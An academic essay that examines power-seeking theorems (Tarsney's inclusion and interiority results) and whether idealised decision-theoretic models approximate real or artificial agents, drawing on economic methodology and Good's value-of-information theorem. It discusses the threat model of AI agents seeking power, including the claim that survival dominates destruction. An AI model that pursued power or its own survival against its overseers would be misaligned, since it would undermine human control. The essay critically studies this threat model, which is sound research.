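# Whether idealised models usefully approximate the power of real agents

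## What makes one position more powerful than another?

In decision theory, power is an agent's ability to influence which outcomes occur. Theorists often measure it by the range of futures an agent can bring about, so an agent with more money, more time or better information has more power. Power in this sense looks useful for almost any purpose, and several philosophers and computer scientists have proved theorems showing that, for most goals, agents tend to choose more power over less. These theorems concern simplified agents in simplified situations, so their relevance to people, firms or artificial agents depends on how closely the simple cases approximate the real ones.

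The wider thesis is called instrumental convergence, and most of the debate about it concerns artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard statement of it in 2012: some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits this into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents would pursue those things. A person may find money helpful for nearly everything and still refuse to rob a bank, out of concern for other people and for the law. Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*, noting that a billion dollars would be useful but the time needed to make it may be worth more than the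 money. A theorem that predicts behaviour therefore has to be about what agents choose, and has to account for the drawbacks of each choice.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves results about choice that assume a finite sequence of choices and chance events and leave open which final outcomes the agent values. Earlier theorems assumed agents that maximise a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less, or environments with special rules for how resources grow.

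### From a tree to a set of lotteries

A decision tree is a diagram of such a sequence. Squares mark the agent's choices, circles mark chance events, and every path ends in an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains utility with three holiday destinations, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, which can also serve as the outcomes of a small tree. A traveller must first take one of two free tickets. The fixed ticket leads to a second choice, between Amsterdam and a coin toss that decides between Bangkok and Cardiff. The flexible ticket leads to those same two options and a third, Cardiff for certain.

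A strategy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, at every square in the tree. Once the traveller has a strategy, the outcome depends only on chance, so each strategy yields a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over final outcomes.

To compare lotteries, decision theorists give each outcome a number, its utility, which represents how strongly the agent wants it. The encyclopedia's traveller likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, so Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. This traveller is also indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, which puts Bangkok at 3/4. The expected utility of any lottery is then the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

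EU = p(Amsterdam) × 0 + p(Bangkok) × 3/4 + p(Cardiff) × 1

| Plan | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ticket, then Amsterdam | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed ticket, then the coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Flexible ticket, then Amsterdam | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flexible ticket, then the coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Flexible ticket, then Cardiff | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

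An expected-utility maximiser picks the lottery with the highest number in the last column. This one takes the flexible ticket and goes to Cardiff.

Each ticket puts the traveller in a position, meaning a point of choice together with everything the traveller could still do from there. A position is worth as much to a maximiser as the best lottery it offers, so the fixed ticket is worth 7/8 and the flexible ticket is worth 1. This value depends only on the set of lotteries still available, not on how the traveller reached the position or the shape of the tree behind it.

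With three outcomes, that set can be drawn in a triangle with Amsterdam at the top, Bangkok at the bottom left and Cardiff at the bottom right. Each point in the triangle is a lottery over the three cities. A corner gives its city for certain, a point on an edge gives the city at the opposite corner no chance, and the centre gives each city a one-third chance. The coin toss is the midpoint of the bottom edge. Because the traveller may also randomise between plans, every point on the straight line between two available lotteries is available too. The fixed ticket therefore covers the vertical line from the top corner to the middle of the bottom edge. The flexible ticket covers the right half of the triangle, including that line.

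Utility is a direction in the same triangle. Lotteries of equal expected utility lie on parallel straight lines, and a maximiser moves across those lines towards higher utility until it can go no further within the region. With four outcomes the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and with more it can't be drawn, but the geometry works the same way.

### An agent with unknown goals

An observer who does not know the agent's goals does not know the direction. Tarsney models this ignorance by drawing the agent's utilities at random, each between 0 and 1, subject to three conditions.

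The draw is symmetric, which means that rearranging the utilities among the outcomes does not change how likely the assignment is. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are as probable as 1, 0 and 3/4. The draw is also regular. A utility function over three outcomes is a point in a cube with one axis for each outcome, and regularity means that every part of the cube with positive volume has a probability above zero, so no such region of possible goals is ruled out. Finally, the draw is almost surely non-uniform, which means that the probability of equal utilities for all outcomes is zero. This assumption is reasonable because something that did not care at all what happened would hardly count as an agent.

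A random agent is an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities come from a draw of this kind and who breaks ties at random, with equal probability. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or spread evenly over the range. The theorems hold for any distribution that meets the three conditions, and because they are this general, they give little information about exact probabilities.

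Tarsney's model also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities will stay the same and that it will go on maximising them. Ulysses, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, would most like to hear the sirens and then sail home, but he foresees that their song will change what he wants, so he does better to have himself bound to the mast. Sailing unbound would leave him more options but be worse for him. In economics, *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini 2001) allows for agents like this. It extends David Kreps's work on people who prefer flexible menus because they are unsure of their future tastes, and it lets the agent prefer commitment in some contingencies. The agent in that model is uncertain, whereas in Tarsney's the observer is uncertain and the agent knows what it wants and will want. An extra option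 does such an agent no harm if it can ignore the option without loss.

Instrumental convergence now has three grades, which depend on how a random agent chooses between two ranked positions. A ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform draw.

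### Power as inclusion

The simplest way to compare the power of two positions is by inclusion. Let L(t) be the set of lotteries available from position t. Position t has at least as much power as position s when every lottery in L(s) is also in L(t), and strictly more when L(t) also contains a lottery that L(s) lacks. The flexible ticket has strictly more power than the fixed one, because its set of lotteries is a half-triangle and the fixed ticket's set is only the left border of that half-triangle.

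Tarsney proves that inclusion is weakly convergent and that strict inclusion is strictly, but not absolutely, convergent (Proposition 1).

1. Whatever the agent's goals, its best lottery in L(s) is also in L(t). So t is worth at least as much as s, and no agent strictly prefers s. Agents without a strict preference split evenly, which already gives weak convergence.
2. Suppose now that L(t) contains a lottery x that is not in L(s). Because L(s) has no dents and includes its own border, a straight line can separate x from the whole of L(s). The direction that points from that line towards x corresponds to a utility function, and an agent with this utility function ranks x above everything in L(s).
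3. Call the gap in expected utility between x and the best lottery in L(s) δ. If the utility of each outcome changes by less than half of δ, then x loses less than half of δ and its best rival gains less than half of δ, so x stays ahead. A whole neighbourhood of utility functions therefore prefers t.
4. By regularity, that neighbourhood has a probability above zero. Some random agents strictly prefer t, none strictly prefer s, and the rest toss a coin. The agent is more likely than not to choose t.

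The two tickets show why the result falls short of absolute convergence. Only a traveller who likes Cardiff best gains from the flexible ticket. One who likes Amsterdam best can go there on either ticket, and one who likes Bangkok best would rather take the coin toss, which both tickets offer, than go to Cardiff for certain. If no two cities tie for favourite, then by symmetry a third of random agents like Cardiff best and choose the flexible ticket. The rest are equally likely to choose either ticket, so the probability that a random agent chooses the flexible one is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3.

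More generally, if a share q of random agents strictly prefers the larger set and the rest toss a coin, the probability of choosing the larger set is (1 + q)/2. When the larger set adds very little, q may be tiny and the probability barely above one half. Proposition 1 therefore guarantees that the larger set is favoured, but not by any minimum amount, and most of the agents who choose the more powerful position may do so by coin toss.

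Inclusion's great advantage is that it needs no assumption about how goals are distributed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses the same ordering for Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent moving between states where the next state depends only on the present state and action. One state is at least as powerful as another when the futures the agent can induce from it include all those it can induce from the other. Oberman points out that this holds exactly when the agent can do at least as well from the first state, whatever its utility function. If inclusion fails, there is some goal for which the second state is better. Any numerical measure of power that never falls when the set of futures grows agrees with inclusion wherever inclusion gives a ranking, so such measures can conflict with each other only over pairs that inclusion leaves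 unranked.

### Power as interiority

A stronger definition avoids the problem raised by the coin-tossers. Under interiority, t has more power than s when all of L(s) lies in the interior of L(t). This means that any lottery available from s can be changed slightly in any direction and still be available from t.

Suppose the traveller has to rely on a careless booking office, which sends customers to the city they ask for 50% of the time and to each of the other two 25% of the time. A better office sends them to the right city 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. In the picture, the careless office gives a small triangle around the centre, and the better office gives a larger triangle around that one, with a gap on all sides.

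Proposition 2 is that interiority is absolutely convergent. The agent's favourite lottery in L(s) lies in the interior of L(t), so every lottery close enough to it is also in L(t). Unless the agent's utility function is uniform, at least one outcome has a higher utility than another. Moving a small enough amount of probability from the worse outcome to the better one gives a lottery that is still in L(t) and that the agent prefers to anything it could get from s. A uniform utility function has probability zero, so a random agent chooses t with probability 1.

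For the traveller who values Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 3/4 and Cardiff at 1, the careless office is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 3/4, or 0.6875, and the better office is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 3/4, or 0.875. The better office is therefore worth 0.1875 more. This margin depends on the traveller's goal, but it is never below 0.15 if the best city counts as 1 and the worst as 0.

Interiority is harder to satisfy than it looks. A lottery that gives some outcome no chance lies on the edge of the triangle, and no set of lotteries can extend beyond the edge. So if an agent can rule out even one outcome from its present position, no other position is more powerful by interiority. In the first example, no position is more powerful than either ticket on this definition, since each ticket lets the traveller rule out Bangkok by flying to Amsterdam.

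Gallow objects to results of this kind. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, then power is useful by definition, in the way that cost-free birthday candles are useful, and nobody concludes from their usefulness that superintelligent machines will carry birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the propositions are elementary but not tautologies, and that Gallow's definition refers to the ends an agent has, whereas inclusion and interiority do not. The objection still applies to inclusion, because a free candle adds a lottery or two to the agent's set, which is enough for strictly more power and for a tilt, perhaps a tiny one, in favour of candles. Interiority excludes candles because they extend the set in only one direction.

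Tarsney's better reply is that an agent that strictly prefers a position will accept some risk to reach it. If the better booking office came with a chance p of being sent straight to Amsterdam instead, the traveller above would accept that chance up to about 21 per cent, where 0.875 × (1 − p) falls to 0.6875. Under interiority, every agent with non-uniform utilities would accept some risk of this sort, whereas under inclusion only some would.

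### Survival, information and resources

According to Tarsney, most of the things that writers on instrumental convergence expect agents to want are special cases of these two relations. Each requires some idealisation, but the amount varies.

A destroyed agent has no further choices, so its position offers a single lottery, represented by one point in the triangle. Tarsney writes that, with "a modicum of idealization", the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Survival is then more powerful than destruction by inclusion, and typically by interiority as well, unless the point lies exactly on the border of what the survivor can reach. This exception may be less rare than it sounds. If even one outcome cannot happen once the agent is gone, the point lies on the edge of the triangle itself, and only the inclusion comparison still holds. The idealization also overlooks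 the difference between a world with an idle agent and a world with no agent, which matters for some goals. Gallow mentions an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence, which it would not achieve by doing nothing.

Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries an agent can choose from. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent that cannot look first has a one-half chance of the prize whichever door it picks. If it can look, it can pick the right door, pick the wrong one, or ignore what it saw, and by randomising among these it can give itself any chance of the prize from zero to one. In general, looking first amounts to passing through a chance event and then facing the same actions as before. For each action, the lotteries after looking average out to the lottery it offered at the start, so an agent that ignores what it learns can still get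 every lottery it could get before. This argument is closely related to Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. It idealises by assuming that looking uses no resources and that all the old actions remain available afterwards.

Tarsney suggests that resources such as money, energy or computing power may give a position interiority because, like the better booking office, they raise the chance of success whatever the agent attempts. Tarsney calls this connection "a bit more tenuous", since supposing that generic resources help with every end requires a good deal of idealisation. For example, Gallow describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and a detour to collect resources would delay the delivery.

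### The claim that the relations approximate real choices

Tarsney grants that most choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so a real agent will rarely if ever face two options that inclusion or interiority ranks. But Tarsney argues by analogy that the two relations may give "an idealized but still useful approximate description" of a class of real choices. Good's theorem and results about infinitely repeated games are informative, even though information is almost never free and real games end. Tarsney expects inclusion and interiority to predict most where an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty.

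To say that the model approximates real cases, we need a measure of how close they are to it, and the definitions don't provide one. Final outcomes are complete descriptions of how things end up, so if the flexible ticket costs one cent, "Cardiff" and "Cardiff, one cent poorer" are different outcomes, and the two tickets no longer have any lottery in common. Inclusion, which held when both tickets were free, now fails completely, and it would fail no worse if the flexible ticket cost a thousand pounds. However, the margin by which an agent prefers one ticket to the other does come in degrees. The traveller who loves Cardiff gains 1/8 from the flexible ticket and won't notice the cent. The traveller who loves Bangkok valued the two tickets equally, so the cent makes the fixed one better. If the two relations approximately describe real choices, it will be because enough agents have margins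 too large for the departures from the model to reverse.

The departures come from several directions, since the propositions rest on all of these conditions:

- Power is free. The agent pays nothing, risks nothing and loses no time in reaching the more powerful position or in keeping it.
- One set of lotteries contains the other. When each option offers something that the other lacks, neither relation ranks them, and the propositions are silent.
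- The tree has a definite end and a definite list of outcomes. A modeller who looks further ahead, or who describes the outcomes more finely, may find different sets of lotteries in the same situation.
- The agent always finds its best lottery, and searching costs it nothing. Gallow observes that a longer menu takes longer to deliberate over, so that wanting a shorter one is not irrational.
- Other people do not respond. In the tree they appear only as chance events with probabilities that stay put whatever the agent acquires, whereas a larger menu than one's neighbours have may, as Gallow also notes, bring resentment and competition.

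## How can a model with false assumptions inform us about real choices?

Almost no choice that a person or firm makes meets the conditions behind Tarsney's propositions. Economists have long faced the same complaint about their models, and they and philosophers of science have developed several replies.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that the only test of a theory is whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand. One of his examples is the formula s = ½gt², which gives the distance s that a body falls in time t under gravity g. The formula is exact in a vacuum. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and that number alone can't show whether the pressure is close enough to zero for the formula to work, because the formula is accurate enough for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather.

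A model can fit the same firms for one question but not for another. Perfect competition assumes that no firm can influence the price of its product. Friedman expected this assumption to give broadly correct results about how a permanent tax rise would affect cigarette prices. But it would have failed during the Second World War, when the US government capped prices while costs rose. Perfect competitors would have cut production, but the cigarette firms largely kept to the legal price and produced substantially more. Friedman thought they did this because each firm wanted to protect its brand and market share.

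On this view, whether power is nearly free depends on the choice being made. It may be nearly free for a firm choosing between two overdrafts, but far from free when the same firm considers buying a competitor.

In *Economic Models* (1978), the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian raise a serious problem for Friedman's position. Economists often want to know what will happen after conditions change, when there is no record of successful predictions to consult. To trust a model then, they have to believe that its conclusions are accurate because its assumptions are accurate. Theorems about power face the same problem, since Tarsney expects them to be most predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and nobody has a record of how such agents choose.

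### What an assumption is for

In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, the philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981) traced Friedman's position to a failure to separate three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is a claim that some factor has a negligible effect on the thing under study. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the logical development of the theory.

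"Power is free" could be any of these. As a negligibility assumption, it means that what agents give up to gain power is too small to alter the choices in question, which is a factual claim and may be wrong. As a domain assumption, it cannot be refuted, but it limits the propositions to cases that hardly ever occur. As a heuristic assumption, it is a temporary simplification on the way to a later theorem that includes what agents give up. Tarsney's claim that the model approximately describes real choices requires the negligibility assumption.

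Theorists often don't know whether a factor is negligible, but assume it away because they can't solve the problem otherwise. In *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, Hindriks (2005) adds a category for such cases, the tractability assumption. His main example is Robert Solow's 1957 measure of productivity growth, which is the growth of output minus the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of costs. Those shares depend on marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), which economists can't observe. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, and used shares of income instead.

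Productivity measured by Solow's method rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall later dropped Solow's assumption of perfect competition, let firms charge more than marginal cost, and argued that the assumption had caused at least part of the apparent cycle. So an assumption that a theorist makes only to get an answer can create a finding. Hall exposed this problem by relaxing the assumption, and sorting Solow's assumptions into kinds would not have revealed it.

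### Approximations and caricatures

Gibbard and Varian have a stricter account of what it takes for a model to be an approximation. A model by itself is about no firm or traveller in particular, so it is neither true nor false. Once somebody applies it to a particular case, its assumptions become claims about that case, and nearly always false ones. The theorist chooses a tolerance ε for errors in the conclusions. The hypothesis is then that there is some δ for which two things hold:

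- The assumptions are within δ of the truth in this case.
- In every possible case where the assumptions are within δ of the truth, the conclusions are within ε of it.

The two booking offices meet this standard. Suppose the better office starts to charge a fee that lowers that office's value to each traveller by less than 0.15, the smallest margin by which any of them prefers it. The assumption that power is free is now false, but every traveller still chooses the better office. Here δ is 0.15, and the conclusion has no error.

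Gibbard and Varian admit that economists can rarely fill in such numbers. They suggest other kinds of evidence, such as evidence that the errors in a model's assumptions are not systematic. If some managers produce slightly too much and others slightly too little, the mistakes may cancel out across an industry. This gives some reassurance about the assumption that agents always find their best lottery, but none about the price of power, because a price pushes every agent in the same direction.

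In other models, the modeller distorts reality on purpose to isolate one factor whose effects a more faithful model might obscure. Gibbard and Varian call these caricatures. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, for example, education doesn't make workers more productive. Employers may still want graduates, because people who can finish a degree tend to be those who will do the job well. The assumption separates the effect of a degree as a signal of ability from the effect of the skills education teaches, though Spence didn't believe that education was useless.

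Tarsney's propositions may work better as caricatures than as approximations. They isolate the attraction of having more options by assuming that nothing counts against gaining power. But this supports a weaker conclusion, because the tendency a caricature reveals may be present in every choice and still decide very few of them. The model doesn't give the share of choices that the attraction of power decides, just as Spence's model alone doesn't give the share of graduate pay that comes from signalling.

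The word "caricature" could also become an excuse for any model. Russell Dancy, replying to Gibbard and Varian in the same issue of the journal, wrote that critics of mainstream economics object to its particular models, which they consider poor and "not selective but fictional", rather than to models as such.

### Models as possible worlds

*Credible Worlds*, by the economist Robert Sugden (2000), accepts that good models may be fictions and asks what makes some of them informative. One of its two examples is George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. Sellers know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them, and these are worth p/2 to them on average. The average car on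 offer is therefore worth 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4 to a buyer, who won't pay p for it. The same is true at every price, so nobody trades.

His other example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Schelling told readers to scatter pennies and dimes over an eight-by-eight grid and to move any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when a coin needs only a third of its neighbours to be its own kind, the coins end up in sharply separate blocks.

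Sugden thinks that Schelling made up the city on his grid rather than reaching it by leaving things out of a real one, since no omissions would turn Norwich into a chequerboard. The step from the grid to real cities is an induction, similar to the one people make when they see segregated housing in Baltimore and Philadelphia and expect to find it in Cleveland. According to Sugden, the induction is stronger the more easily we can believe that the world of the model could be real. Its assumptions have to fit together and fit what we know about causes, much as the characters in a realistic novel have to behave like people. Ariel Rubinstein similarly reads infinitely repeated games as pictures of how the players see their situation.

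Sugden concedes that he has nothing like a complete account of credibility. Even a complete account would not show that a model explains a real case, because a credible story can be false. A reader may well believe that mild preferences could divide a city and still want evidence that those preferences, rather than banks' lending rules, divided Detroit.

The random agent is only partly credible by this standard. Many real people like to have more options. But the symmetric draw of goals represents an observer who has no idea whether the agent would rather be well or ill, and few observers of real people know that little. Part of the inclusion result doesn't depend on this draw, because as long as gaining power requires no sacrifice, no agent strictly prefers the smaller set of lotteries, whatever its goal.

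### When the limit is unlike its neighbours

Tarsney's analogies both involve a limit. In one, the cost of information falls to zero, and in the other, the number of rounds in a game grows without end. Free power is also a limit, approached as the price of power falls to zero. Whether a limit is a good guide to nearby cases depends on the case, and the philosopher of science John Norton (2012) draws a distinction in *Approximation and Idealization* that explains why.

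For Norton, an approximation is an inexact description of the thing under study. An idealisation is a separate system, real or imaginary, and some of its properties inexactly describe the thing under study. Take a body falling from rest through a thin medium with a small friction coefficient k. Its speed at time t is

v = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

For a body falling through air, "v = gt" is a good approximation early in the fall. A body falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt, is an idealisation, an imaginary system described by the false assumption "there is no air". We can always drop the imaginary system and keep the formula, but we can't always find an imaginary system that fits a good formula.

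An idealised model can accurately describe a long capsule. A capsule made of a cylinder of radius 1 and length a, with a hemisphere on each end, has surface area 2πa + 4π and volume πa + 4π/3. The ratio of area to volume approaches 2 as a grows, and is about 2.01 when a is 100. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it approximates any long capsule of that radius well.

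Stretching the sphere evenly in one direction instead produces an ellipsoid of length 2a that tapers towards both ends. For large a, its area is close to π²a and its volume is 4πa/3, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, and never falls below 2.35. The ellipsoids again approach the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is still 2. Using the cylinder's ratio for long ellipsoids would therefore give an error of about 15 per cent, however long they are.

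Both patterns appear among the travellers. Every traveller chooses the better booking office when it is free and at any fee below 0.15. When the flexible ticket is free, a random agent chooses it with probability 2/3, but half of that probability comes from coin tosses. Once the ticket costs anything, only agents who like Cardiff best have a reason to choose it.

| What changes | What it affects | Value just before the limit | Value at the limit |
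|---|---|---|---|
| A capsule gets longer | Area divided by volume | 2 | 2 |
| An ellipsoid gets longer | Area divided by volume | 2.36 | 2 |
| The better office gets cheaper | Probability that a random agent chooses it | 1 | 1 |
| The flexible ticket gets cheaper | Probability that a random agent chooses it | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The conclusion that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the flexible ticket holds only when the ticket is free. Norton's rule for physics is that when a finite system and an infinite one differ, the finite one takes precedence and the physicist changes the infinite one to match. If the same rule applies to prices, the tickets that cost something take precedence over the free ones.

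### Changing one assumption at a time

Modellers can seldom tell from theory alone which false assumptions distort a model's result, so they change the assumptions and check whether the result stays the same. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) argue in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* that much theoretical work in economics consists of such checks, and that passing them gives a result real support. They compare this to triangulation. If several independent methods give the same result, an error in one of them is unlikely to be the reason. For example, Sugden is fairly confident that segregation would still appear in Schelling's model if the squares were replaced with triangles or hexagons.

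Their earlier paper, *Economics as robustness analysis* (2007), states that if a result is robust to an assumption, the falsity of that assumption is no reason to criticise the result. Tarsney's propositions have some robustness of this kind because they cover a whole class of distributions of goals. It is therefore no objection to them that real goals don't follow one particular distribution in that class.

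Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, think that philosophers have exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, and that it helps people discover hypotheses but does not confirm them. Replying in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) attribute two arguments to them: that a robust theorem can't specify a causal mechanism, and that models are rarely independent in the way that triangulation requires. Every version of Schelling's board contains a rule about the neighbours of each coin. If people in some city don't choose their homes with any such rule in mind, a hundred boards of different shapes will give the same result and be wrong about that city.

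The argument about independence also applies to models of power. Theorists have reached similar conclusions with decision trees and with agents that maximise a sum of rewards over time, but all of these models assume that agents choose optimally, so their agreement is no evidence about agents that don't. The modest claim of 2007 still holds, because it covers only the assumptions that somebody has varied. To find out whether it matters what agents give up to gain power, a modeller has to include that sacrifice in the model.

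### Advice and prediction

How much a false assumption matters also depends on whether a theorem is used as advice or as a forecast. If someone refuses free information, a person using Good's theorem as advice will conclude that the refusal was probably a mistake, while a person using it as a forecast has to conclude that the forecast was wrong. Gibbard and Varian likewise separate descriptive models from "ideal" ones, which describe a case that is interesting in its own right or as a point of comparison with reality.

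An adviser can accept the assumption that the agent finds its best lottery, since the advice is meant to help the agent find it. Even so, a person in a hurry may need advice that allows for the time that thinking takes. The assumption that an agent gives up nothing to gain power is a problem even for an adviser, because someone deciding whether to spend ten years making a fortune needs to take those years into account. A forecaster has to worry about both assumptions. The question in Tarsney's title, whether artificial agents will pursue power by default, is a forecasting question. A proof about ideal agents answers it only with a further premise about how closely real agents resemble them, and Richard Ngo has criticised models of optimal agents on this ground.

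### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for an idealised model of power.

1. Does the result hold near the limit? Let the departure from the model shrink towards zero and compare the results along the way with the result at zero. The better booking office passes this test and the flexible ticket fails it.

2. Is the error bounded? A result may hold near the limit without any indication of how near is near enough. For the falling body there is a figure: the vacuum formula overstates the speed by at most a fraction kt/2 of its own value. If k is 0.01 per second, the formula is at most 1 per cent too high after two seconds. A comparable figure for power would be the most that a given price could reduce the probability of choosing the more powerful position.

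3. Is the ranking of options preserved? Agents choose by comparing options, so a large error does no harm if it raises or lowers every option equally, and a tiny one can matter where two options almost tie. The traveller who values Bangkok at 3/4 and Cardiff at 1 prefers the better office by 0.1875. That order survives as long as the model misjudges the value of each office by less than half of this margin.

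4. Does the model predict behaviour? Mathematics can settle the other tests, but this one requires observations of real agents, preferably in cases where a rival model predicts a different choice. A model may pass the rest and fail here because the agents have unusual goals or choose badly. It may also predict well after failing the rest, and Friedman would be content with that, but there would then be little reason to trust it in a new situation. Someone who wants only advice can skip this test.

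## Does free information stay worth having once it has a cost?

Good's theorem is convenient for applying these tests because its mathematics is short and the cost of information is easy to vary. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967 in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. According to the theorem, an expected-utility maximiser never does worse in expectation by gathering free information before a decision, and does better if the information might change its choice.

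In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) credits Janina Hosiasson with proving a more general result before Good did, in the journal *Mind* in 1931. She showed that if two observations cost the same, and one settles everything the other settles and perhaps more, the more informative one is at least as good. Good's theorem follows because making no observation is the least informative case.

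### The proof

Suppose an agent can make an observation before choosing from a fixed list of acts, and the observation will yield exactly one of several reports. Let p(E) be the probability of report E, and let EU(a | E) be the expected utility of act a given that report.

1. Without looking, the agent has to choose one act to cover every report. The best it can get is max over a of Σ p(E) × EU(a | E), where the sum runs over the reports.
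2. After looking, it can choose a different act for each report. This is worth Σ p(E) × (max over a of EU(a | E)).
3. Call the best act without looking a*. After any report the agent can still choose a*, so the best act given that report is worth at least as much as a*.
4. Since this holds for every report, it also holds for their average, and the second sum is at least as large as the first.

Looking is strictly better if there is a nonzero chance of a report that would make another act better than a*. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent to a government that wants to maximise national income. If the government can pick the best tax regime for each state, it will do at least as well as with one regime for the whole country.

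The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- Looking is free. It uses up no money, time or opportunities, and it leaves the acts and the value of each outcome as they were.
- The observation answers a definite question. The possible reports exclude one another, exactly one is true, and the agent learns which.
- The agent has a precise probability for everything relevant and is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means that its new probability for any claim will equal its old probability for that claim given the report.
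- The agent maximises expected utility both before and after looking, and its utilities stay the same.
- Neither looking nor acting affects the facts on which the payoffs depend, or gives any evidence about them. Those facts include what other people do.

The first assumption rules out not only fees but also information that makes one of the options worse. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, imagine someone choosing between going for a walk and reading *Murder on the Orient Express* when a friend offers to name the murderer. The friend charges nothing, but knowing the answer would make the book less fun to read, so the information isn't free in Good's sense.

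### What a signal is worth

Suppose a bet pays 100 if a ball is red and loses 100 if it is black. The probability of red is 0.6, and the agent can decline the bet and get 0. Without further information the bet is worth 60 − 40, or 20, so the agent accepts it.

An agent that can see the ball first will bet only when it is red, which is worth 60. Perfect information therefore adds 40.

Suppose that, instead of the look, the agent gets a signal that shows the right colour 80% of the time. The probability that the ball is red and the signal shows red is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The probability that the ball is black and the signal shows red is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. Betting when the signal shows red therefore adds 48 − 8, or 40, to the agent's expected payoff. Betting when it shows black would add 12 − 32, or −20, so the agent declines. Its expected payoff is now 40, up from 20 without the signal, even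 though it turns down a winning bet 12% of the time.

If the signal is right 60% of the time, the two colours are equally likely after a black signal. Betting is then no worse than declining, so the agent would do just as well to bet without looking.

| Information | Betting on a red signal | Betting on a black signal | Expected payoff | Gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | +60 | −40 | 60 | 40 |
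| 80% accurate | +40 | −20 | 40 | 20 |
| 60% accurate | +20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If utility is proportional to money, a fee is subtracted from each value in the last column. A fee of 5 leaves perfect information worth 35 and the 80% signal worth 15. Any fee, even a penny, turns the 60% signal into a loss.

Good knew that information is rarely free. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes a passage in which Good allowed for a cost that, "although positive, can be ignored". In Musgrave's terms, this is a negligibility assumption. As the table shows, it is true only when the cost is small compared with the gain from looking in the decision at hand, so the same fee of 5 can be negligible for one signal and decisive for another.

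Let V be the gain from a free look and c the cost of looking. Good's theorem guarantees that V is at least 0, so the net gain, V − c, is at least −c. The theorem's guarantee about the value of looking therefore weakens only slightly when c is small. But the rule "always look" fails at every positive cost, because some signals bring no gain to offset it.

The strict part of the theorem helps only a little more. A signal that is 61% accurate might change the agent's choice, so by the theorem it is strictly worth having, but its gain is only 1. Any signal with a positive gain is worth buying if the fee is small enough, but no single positive fee is small enough for all such signals.

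Weak signals are the least likely to be worth their cost. In this example, raising the accuracy from 50% (guesswork) to 60% adds nothing, and each further percentage point adds 1. If accuracy costs 0.5 a point, the first ten points cost 5 and add nothing, while all fifty cost 25 and add 40. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information often has no marginal value. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) cites later work by Chade and Schlee to show that this pattern is "extremely robust" where information is costly.

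### Free information that an agent may refuse

Good's theorem can also fail when information costs nothing, if one of the other assumptions is false.

In evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an act partly by what the act would indicate about the world. Pettigrew points out that Good's theorem does not hold for this theory, and Newcomb's problem shows why. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. If it expected her to take an open box containing $1,000 as well, it has left the closed box empty. Without looking, an evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box and expects $990,000. If she looks first, taking both boxes will be worth $1,000 more whatever she sees, so she will take both. But people who take both usually find the closed box empty, so she expects only $11,000 and would pay a lot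 not to look. A causal decision theorist, who considers only what her act can bring about, takes both boxes either way and has no reason to avoid looking.

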